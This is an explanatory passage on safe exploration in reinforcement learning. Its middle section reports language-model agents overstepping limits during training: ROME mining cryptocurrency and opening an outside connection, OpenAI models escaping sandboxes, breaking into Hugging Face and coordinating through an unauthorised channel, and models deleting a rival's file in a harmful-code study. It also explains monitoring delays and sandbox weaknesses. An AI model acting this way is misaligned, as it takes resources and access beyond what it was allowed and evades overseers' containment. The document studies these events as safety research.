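Penalties for uncertainty can make an agent more cautious than necessary, and bonuses for uncertainty need careful tuning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces both. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws several complete models from a set of possible models and accepts a policy only if its expected cost under each drawn model is within the budget, less a small margin.

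Suppose the budget is 15, the margin is 1, and a policy's cost under five sampled models is 9, 11, 12, 13 and 16. The average is 12.2, so an agent that used only the average would run the policy. SBSRL rejects it because of the fifth model. If later measurements rule out that model's behaviour, SBSRL adjusts the model to fit the data and may then accept the policy.

SBSRL checks a policy before the episode and then runs it to the end, so it doesn't need a backup policy that can take over at any moment. But at least one policy must be safe, by some margin, under every model that is possible at the start.

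This method is safe if at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth, since the margin covers the remaining difference. The number of samples that the proof requires is

log δ / log( 1 − e^(−nK) )

where n is again the number of values that describe the state. K is larger for more irregular dynamics and for a smaller permitted difference between the closest model and the truth. With δ = 5% and K = 2, a state with four values requires about 8,900 models. A state with seven, like that of the race car, requires 3.6 million. In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case.

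SBSRL also treats exploration as a requirement instead of a bonus. It chooses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose total uncertainty reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the most rewarding policy has an uncertainty of 1.2, the agent runs that policy. When that policy's uncertainty drops to 0.6, the agent has to run a more informative one, even if it earns less. Once no safe policy reaches the threshold, there is little left to learn safely, and the agent pursues only reward.

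Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−2δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode and exploration ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then close to the best policy the agent could reach from its initial safe policies by continuous changes, without passing through an unsafe policy. Unlike SOOPER's second theorem, this result does not bound the reward lost during exploration.

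On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. In the first episode, the threshold made little difference because the most rewarding policy was already informative enough.

Vignola and colleagues, who include four of SOOPER's authors, also compared the neural-network version of SBSRL with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SOOPER's prior policy in this test came from the same offline training run as SBSRL's initial model, so the result may not hold for a prior policy from a good simulator.

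They then tested SBSRL on the same type of race car, also at 60 decisions per second. The agent received a short history of past measurements and commands, 45 numbers in total, to help it cope with the delays. It started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and learned over 75 episodes, with a safety budget of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. Across three random seeds, the agent earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the budget. A version that checked only the average prediction of its five models incurred higher safety penalties during training.

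Vignola and colleagues state that their proofs do not cover the neural network version, because nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the truth. This version also needs a reset after every episode. They did not run SOOPER on the car, so the hardware results do not show which of the two algorithms learns faster there.

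## Language-model agents that explore with real tools

The designers of the race car's task knew in advance what counted as harm and could measure it whenever the car touched a tyre. A language model that writes and runs computer commands can do harm that nobody thought to measure. In December 2025 a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had mined cryptocurrency on its training servers, although none of its tasks required this.

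### From commands to scores

When a language model works as an agent, some of the text it writes is a tool call, such as a command to run a program or edit a file. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats a tool call as an action whose result becomes part of the next observation. The state is the whole history of the attempt, including every earlier command and result, so an agent almost never visits the same state twice. Methods that count visits to each state, such as DOPE, are therefore of no use here.

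*Sandman* (2026) describes a typical attempt at a programming task. The agent receives a description of a bug and works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains a copy of the software. When the agent stops, the training system applies the agent's code changes to a fresh copy in another sandbox and runs tests. The test results determine the reward.

This reward depends only on the code changes. If the agent also contacted another computer, the tests would not detect it, and the contact would have happened before the agent was scored.

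The training system in *Sandman* compares each attempt with others at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. Training makes the commands in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If a needless command occurs in one passing attempt and three failing ones, the effects cancel, since 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. If it occurs by chance in both passing attempts and only one failing one, the total is 2 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, and the command becomes more likely even though it did not help.

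Rare commands also get many chances to occur. With 2,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 50 commands per attempt, an agent issues 1.6 million commands. If a type of command has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each time, it has an 80% chance of occurring at least once.

### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, a language-model agent. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. For reinforcement learning, the team selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty. An attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed all the tests.

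The team learned of the problem from a firewall run by Alibaba's cloud service, not from its training data. The firewall had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was an attempt to reach internal network resources, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker.

But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which the agent used tools and ran code. The team found in the logs that the agent itself had issued the commands. In the most striking case, it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access to the server. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

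None of this was part of the tasks or needed to complete them. The team infers that a language-model agent can spontaneously take dangerous and unauthorised actions during reinforcement learning, and calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools. The match between the traffic and the logs is good evidence that the agent was responsible. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour is weaker, because the team reports no counts and no comparison with the same model before that training.

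The team responded by creating new data for later training. It built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a code-editing task where changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and then produced example solutions that avoid the hazards. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also tightened the model's restrictions, but the team's own account of its response describes only the new data.

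### Why similar commands are not similarly safe

Turchetta and colleagues' rover could judge a square safe because the ground nearby was safe. This kind of inference is unreliable for commands, because commands that look similar can have very different effects. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a single character from one that deletes everything on the disk.

Suppose a safety measure gives the harmless command a value of 1 and the destructive one a value of −1. If distance is the number of characters that differ, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 2 per character. A value of 1 then certifies only commands less than half a character away, that is, only the command itself. A measure based on meaning might do better, but it would also have to account for the situation, since the same delete command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

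A cost budget requires a way to measure the cost, though not a distance between commands. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) points out that constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that the constraint is available as a cost, label, preference or observation. In a system of language-model agents, the relevant tool call may be missing from the logs. ROME's firewall produced a usable signal, but the team had to match it to individual attempts afterwards.

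Designers can still block individual commands, as the Atari overseers did with joystick moves. ROME's software has an optional check that intercepts destructive commands before they run. But such a check has to recognise the danger from the command and its context, and an agent that can write its own programs can produce the same effect in many other ways.

### Limiting the consequences instead

A sandbox lets the agent try commands that might be unsafe while limiting what they can affect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as essential for agents that operate websites, because exploration includes actions that the designers did not anticipate. It recommends doing reinforcement learning in a sandbox or against an imitation of the website's internal systems, followed by a dry run in which actions have no real effect. Under its recommendations, only the finished agent may use the live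 site, and a human must confirm risky actions.

Inside a sandbox, nearly every mistake is reversible. The software that ran ROME's sandboxes can reset an environment to its starting state. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can save a snapshot of its disk at any point and later restore it as a new sandbox. The agent can then recover from states that would otherwise be traps, such as a computer whose files have all been deleted. Snapshots thus give the agent the ability to return, which the Mars rover had to ensure by planning.

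A reset cannot recall a message that has left the sandbox or recover computing time used for mining. Discarding the data from an attempt doesn't undo its outside effects either. ROME's training system rejects attempts that involve temporary service failures or repeated illegal tool calls, because their scores are unreliable. The agent therefore learns nothing from those attempts, even if they had effects outside the sandbox.

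ROME's sandboxes also had a component for controlling outgoing network traffic, but it failed to stop the connections, and the team's account gives no reason. The firewall outside the sandbox revealed them.

### When the agent tests the boundary

The safety of a sandbox, like the pendulum's safe region, depends on the agent's policy. A sandbox may become less safe as the policy improves, because a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in it.

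In July 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI got around their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training had already found unintended ways onto the internet in May. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox could reach.

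According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and strengthened the isolation of its sandboxes and networks. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

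The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 360 in that hour, so monitoring can stop a long intrusion but cannot replace safeguards that work immediately.

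The upgrades did not prevent another sandbox escape, and OpenAI paused training again in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed in October after OpenAI barred internet access for the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Such tests help engineers repair flaws, but unlike the proofs for SafeMPC or SOOPER, they do not bound the probability of a failure such as another escape.

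### What the agent does not see

OpenAI's advanced AI models now use a stored version of the web during training, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. If the isolation holds, the agent's state-visitation distribution includes no live websites. The agent can learn to find information on a saved page, but it cannot observe how a live site responds to a new request.

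ROME's team built an imitation online shop from real product catalogues, where the agent could search, choose options and place orders. The agent could practise buying without spending money, but only under conditions the designers had included. The team also left out tasks that relied on outside services that might limit or block the agent's requests, because these made the rewards unreliable. As a result, the agent got little practice in responding when a service refuses a request.

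This is the same difficulty as moving a robot from a simulator to the real world, and it means that some exploration has to happen after training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that agents often don't explore enough. In an unfamiliar environment, they tend to act too early on what they learned in training, and training them to complete tasks does not reliably fix this. The paper proposes giving the agent a fixed number of interactions to learn about its surroundings before it starts the task. This improved the agent's performance, but on a live system those interactions can do harm, so they need their own limits.

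Other researchers are trying to make agents explore more widely during training. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent writes a short strategy in plain language and then chooses commands to carry it out. Trying varied strategies let it solve tasks that were too difficult for the original model. This variety could also produce more commands that the sandbox's designers did not expect.

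### Harmful code in ordinary programming exercises

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models write harmful code during reinforcement learning. The models solved ordinary programming problems, and the reward depended only on whether their programs passed the tests. The researchers varied the instructions before each problem. Some told the model to do something harmful, some hinted at it, and some only gave background that might provide a motive. In one example, the background describes a developer who worries that a rival model will make his work worthless, and the model being trained adds code that deletes the rival's file.

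They wrote 36 sets of instructions of each kind and tested eight models. A training run counted as harmful if automated checks found at least one harmful action. The table shows the scores for six of the models, averaged over ten types of harm:

| Model | Direct instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
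| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% |

With background alone, the eight models' harm rates ranged from 3.3% to 74.4%. Both Qwen models did less harm when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. However, each reasoning model was run only once per set of instructions to limit computing, and the 3.3% corresponds to a single harmful run out of 36.

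The scores measure the risk of a whole training run, which can be high even if harmful programs are very rare. If a run consisted of 10,000 independent programs, an average of only about 1.4 harmful programs per 10,000 would give a 74.4% chance of at least one. The risk of the whole run is the relevant measure for irreversible actions. But the experimenters wrote the background stories to provide a motive, so the scores do not show how often ordinary training leads to such actions.

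### Exploration or a badly specified reward

Berkenkamp's two sources of unsafe behaviour, an unknown environment and a wrongly specified objective, are hard to tell apart in these cases. If the objective is wrong, an agent may earn its reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. More data can make this worse, because an agent that knows more can exploit the reward more reliably.

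Zhang and colleagues distinguish the behaviour in their experiment from reward hacking because deleting a rival's file does not help a program pass its tests. The behaviour is not clearly exploration either, because the model may be continuing the story in its instructions, as it learned to do from text before reinforcement learning began.

ROME's mining did not help it pass tests either, so the reward is unlikely to have favoured it directly. Training may have reinforced it by chance, as with the needless command in the example of eight attempts, or the model may have had the tendency from the start. The reward also did not penalise diverting processors, which is a flaw in its specification. To separate these explanations, the team would need to know how often the model mined before reinforcement learning, whether the rate rose during training, and whether attempts that included mining earned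 higher scores.

OpenAI has some of this evidence for a model behind the Hugging Face incident. Attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and training then reinforced them. This suggests that the model found the behaviour through exploration and that the reward strengthened it. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in the later tests.

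The reward can also determine how much an agent explores. If success earns 1 and both failure and stopping earn 0, an agent loses nothing by trying ever riskier strategies on a task it cannot solve. In the tests that led to the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI is now expanding its use of rewards for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. If stopping earned 0.2, an agent would benefit from continuing only if its chance of success were above 20%. An agent that overestimated its chances could still continue, and a sandbox would still have to contain its actions.

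## Safe regions that safe exploration cannot find

An agent with precise measurements, a valid Lipschitz constant and unlimited time can still miss safe policies. Suppose an engineer tunes a robot's controller by changing a single number, its gain. Gains from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 9 are safe, but the robot falls at any gain in between. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Berkenkamp extended to tune a quadrotor, starts at a gain of 2 and enlarges its safe set much as the Mars rover does. If the safety measure is v at one gain, SafeOpt can certify other gains up to v/L away, where L is the Lipschitz constant. But the measure falls to zero at a gain of 4, so that gain must be at least v/L away. The certified range therefore can't extend past 4, however precisely SafeOpt measures v, and SafeOpt never finds the best gain if it is 8.

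A rover would have to drive across such a gap. The engineer can type in 8 without passing through 5, but still needs evidence that 8 is safe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets that evidence by running the untested controller on the robot and switching to a backup policy if needed. There is usually time to switch because a bad controller takes a moment to do harm.

### Trying controllers that may be unsafe

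GoSafe begins by running SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state. It then varies the starting state to find the states from which the known controllers can keep the robot safe. This produces a map of safe states with a backup policy for each. GoSafe tries controllers outside the safe set only after building this map. If the robot reaches the border of the map during a run, the backup policy takes over. Otherwise, the new controller joins the safe set and SafeOpt expands from there. An interrupted controller may have been safe, so GoSafe reconsiders it if the map later grows past the state where the backup took over.

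GoSafe needs a safe initial controller, known Lipschitz constants, a bound on how irregular the safety measure is, and continuous monitoring of the robot. Baumann and colleagues prove that it then satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1−δ. It finds the best controller only if that controller never takes the robot to the border of the largest map GoSafe can learn. For example, a controller may safely swing a pole through a wide arc before balancing it, but GoSafe will interrupt it every time if no known controller could recover from the middle of the arc.

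GoSafe tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to build the map, it began trying controllers whose safety was uncertain. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best one in the first. The pole never fell in any run. A competing method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them found a similar controller within 28 trials in one run, with ten falls, and within 18 trials in another, with seven falls. Avoiding falls on this pendulum therefore took over a hundred extra trials, for a small improvement in the controller.

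Building the map is impractical for most robots because GoSafe divides the state space into a grid, which is difficult in more than three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by reusing data from safe runs. If a controller kept the robot safe for a whole run, it would also keep the robot safe starting from any state along the way, since what happens next depends only on the present state. GoSafeOpt therefore stores every state it visits in a safe run, along with the controller used.

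While it tries an uncertain controller, GoSafeOpt compares the robot's state x with these stored states. It lets the run continue as long as at least one stored state x_s satisfies

l ≥ L ( |x − x_s| + Ξ )

where l is the worst-case safety margin of the stored controller and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements. With l = 0.10, L = 1 and Ξ = 0.02, the robot may stray up to 0.08 from the stored state. If L is 2, it may stray only 0.03.

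This works for constraints that must hold at every moment, such as keeping a minimum distance from a wall, but not for a cost budget. The uncertain controller and the backup could each stay within the budget but together exceed it. SOOPER avoids this by counting the cost already incurred when determining whether to switch to the backup.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In a simulated reaching task, a grid search over settings had found two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the first and barely improved on its starting controller, while GoSafeOpt reached the second and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid. Over 20 runs, the average safety rate was 100% for SafeOpt and 99.9% for GoSafeOpt. Its failures occurred during ordinary expansion, not while it was trying uncertain controllers.

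On the real arm, which had to follow a path close to a wall, GoSafeOpt had no failures in three runs of 50 trials. Its controller was better than the one found by a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems, and it tracked the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings did. But nobody could check whether the real arm had separate safe regions, so only the results from the simulation and the Furuta pendulum show the method moving from one safe region to another.

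### When the safe set and the model stop improving

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study how far an agent can enlarge its safe set if it uses all its data as well as possible. They start from a mutual dependence. An agent needs a less uncertain model to enlarge its safe set, but it needs data from a larger safe set to make the model less uncertain.

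Their model lists, for every state and action, all the next states that are still possible. The safe set, which they call a feasible zone, contains state-action pairs that meet the constraint now and lead only to states where the agent again has a safe action. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. It computes the largest safe set under the current model.
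2. It measures every state-action pair in that set, then uses the Lipschitz constant to rule out possibilities elsewhere.

Suppose states are positions on a line, positions above 7 are unsafe, and the agent has measured an action that leads to position 5. For another state-action pair at a distance of 1 from the measured pair, the model allows any next position from 2 to 9. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the next position must lie within 2 of position 5, so only 3 to 7 remain. If the agent can stay safe starting from any position in that range, the new pair joins the safe set. With a constant of 4, the limits would be 1 and 9, so the measurement would rule out nothing and the pair would stay forbidden.

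The researchers describe the second step as a graph problem. Each point is a possible transition, consisting of a state, an action and a next state. A line joins two points if they belong to different state-action pairs and both transitions could occur in the same world without breaking the Lipschitz limit. A complete candidate for the true dynamics is then a group of points, one for every state-action pair, with a line between every two of them. SEE may delete any transition that belongs to no such group, because that transition can't be real.

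Finding these groups is closely related to a well-known NP-hard problem, so the practical algorithm uses a simpler test. It deletes a transition if some other state-action pair has no transition compatible with it. This never deletes a true transition, but it can leave impossible ones in the model. Even the simpler test is slow. The pendulum experiment below had 3,087 state-action pairs with up to 29 possible next states each, which gives a worst-case bound of about 700 trillion operations.

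Convergence follows from the two steps. Deleting possible next states can't make a safe pair unsafe, so the safe set never shrinks. A larger safe set provides more data, so the model never becomes more uncertain. With finitely many states and actions, both must stop changing after finitely many rounds. At that point the safe set is the largest one the model allows, and the model is the least uncertain one that data from the safe set allows. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration.

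At the equilibrium, the agent has learned everything it safely can, given its initial model and Lipschitz constant. The model may still be wrong about what lies outside the safe set, and the safe set may be much smaller than it would be with perfect knowledge. An agent with a better initial model could reach a different equilibrium. The method also does not solve the problem of separate safe regions, since exploration that grows outwards from one will probably stay there unless someone restarts the agent in another.

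The experiments used simulated systems with no randomness. One was an object on a line that speeds up or slows down with each push, one was a pendulum, and one was a vehicle steering around an obstacle at constant speed. None of them violated a constraint. The last column compares the final safe set with the largest one possible under perfect knowledge:

| System | Lipschitz constant used | Rounds | Share of largest safe set |
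|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Object on a line | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Object on a line | 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Vehicle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

For the object on a line, overestimating the constant by 16% reduced the safe set from everything to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration succeeds, without going below the true value. But the agent cannot be sure when to stop, because data from inside the safe set can prove that an estimate is too low, but not that it is high enough for places the agent has never been.

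The initial models were also better than most models available in practice. They centred the possible next states on the true one, and for the object and the pendulum they included the exact dynamics of a small region. When the experimenters reduced that region to a single state and action for the object on a line, SEE stopped after one round, having found 0.04% of the largest safe set.

### Learning about the wrong policy

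An agent with a task does not need to map everything. Berkenkamp describes two ways an agent that explores more selectively can get stuck. In each, the agent has three policies to choose from.

In the first example, a policy called "fast" offers the highest reward. It is unsafe, but under the agent's model it could still be safe. A second policy, "steady", is known to be safe and is the best safe choice. A third, "slow", is also safe but earns less, and running it reveals a little about "fast". An agent that wants to know whether "fast" is safe keeps running "slow". Because the measurements are noisy, each run adds some information, but the total is never enough to determine whether "fast" is safe, so the agent never runs "steady".

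The agent can avoid getting stuck by giving up at some point, but it is hard to know when, because a policy that is safe by a narrow margin looks much like one whose safety the agent can never establish. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs 10,000 measurements to reduce the error of their average to 0.01, which is still too large to certify a policy with a margin of 0.01. GoOSE gives up on a target once it has reached a chosen accuracy, so it may abandon some safe targets. Berkenkamp adds that an agent that substitutes the closest safe action, like the one on the number line, gets stuck in the same way.

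In his other example, the agent loses reward through the opposite habit of always picking the most rewarding policy it has certified as safe. Suppose policy A is certified and earns 5 per episode. Policy B is also safe and would earn 8, but the agent can't yet certify it. Policy C is certified and loses 20, but a single run of it would prove that B is safe. The agent runs A forever and learns nothing about B. Running C once would earn 25 less than running A, and the agent would make up the difference after nine episodes of B.

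An ordinary exploration method would try policy B directly because B might be the best. This approach and its guarantees fail once the agent may run only certified policies. The agent sometimes has to choose a policy that performs badly on the task and is useful only for the information it gives about another policy. SBSRL's uncertainty threshold can force such a choice.

### Why trying everything is fatal

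These agents fail because they leave something untried. The agent in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues has the opposite problem, because its guarantee of eventually acting optimally in every computable environment leaves it destroyed or incapacitated. The proof resembles the argument about the unknown place E, where the agent could not tell two worlds apart without going there:

1. Suppose that in some situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries a certain sequence of actions exactly five times and never again.
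2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth try, after which every reward is the highest possible. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never makes a sixth try, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same in both.
4. In the second world it therefore passes up the highest possible reward again and again, which contradicts the guarantee. So it must try every such sequence infinitely often.
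5. If one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities for it stop recurring, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The fourth step is also why they assume that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever in the real world. If it could, it would lose nothing by skipping the sixth try. A nearly identical proof covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

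An agent can avoid this fate by accepting that it may never find the best policy. As a boy, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he leapt from high enough. He never tested it, although he worried that he might be missing out.

A Bayesian agent, which weighs every possibility by its probability, can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever. After the second action gives 0 at step 100, the agent believes there is a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give a reward. Trying it again is worth at most 0.455 on average, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops exploring. This is sensible, but if the second action does start to give a reward, the agent will never find out.

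### Asking a mentor

Someone else may already know much of what an agent can't safely discover. An experienced engineer might be able to name a safe gain between 6 and 9, and a single one would let SafeOpt explore the second region. Cohen and colleagues apply this idea in an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It either acts on its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose the action, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor.

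Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring to the mentor provably falls to zero. Its performance also provably matches or exceeds the mentor's eventually. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers.

The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of the moves and earned more than both the mentor and three agents to which the theorem applies. Mentee still has no overall safety guarantee, because it can walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

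A mentor who blocks dangerous actions, as in the Atari experiments, would interfere less with an agent that already performs well. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking when the mentor can recognise the danger. But a person who would never carry out some complicated, harmful sequence of actions may still fail to recognise it when an agent begins it. In that case, copying the person's actions is safer than relying on their objections.

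*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often such an agent has to ask. In each round the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. With a survival probability of 0.9999 per round, a mentor has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. An agent with 0.999 has a 37% chance, so its regret is about 0.5, although the two differ by less than 0.001 in each round. The total loss over all rounds therefore has to shrink to zero, not just the average loss per round, as in DOPE.

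The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new situation, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L |x − x′|

Here π is the mentor's policy, and μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action y in situation x. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. The agent doesn't need to know L.

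Even with this assumption, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. An example is "brake when the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance". An adversary who chose the exact distance to the car ahead in every round could make the learner keep making mistakes forever, but not if the distances include some randomness. For classes like this, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero as the number of rounds grows.

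Unlike the methods that never exceed a cost budget, the algorithm needs no resets and no safe policy of its own. But regret compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can have no regret and still cause a catastrophe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where an action can permanently change what the agent is able to do later. Its agent also learns without resets, and both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, because the agent has a mentor and can transfer what it learns between similar states. However, the agent may always need the mentor, because the number of questions can keep growing. If it grew with the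 square root of the number of steps, an agent that ran 100 times as long would ask ten times as many questions.
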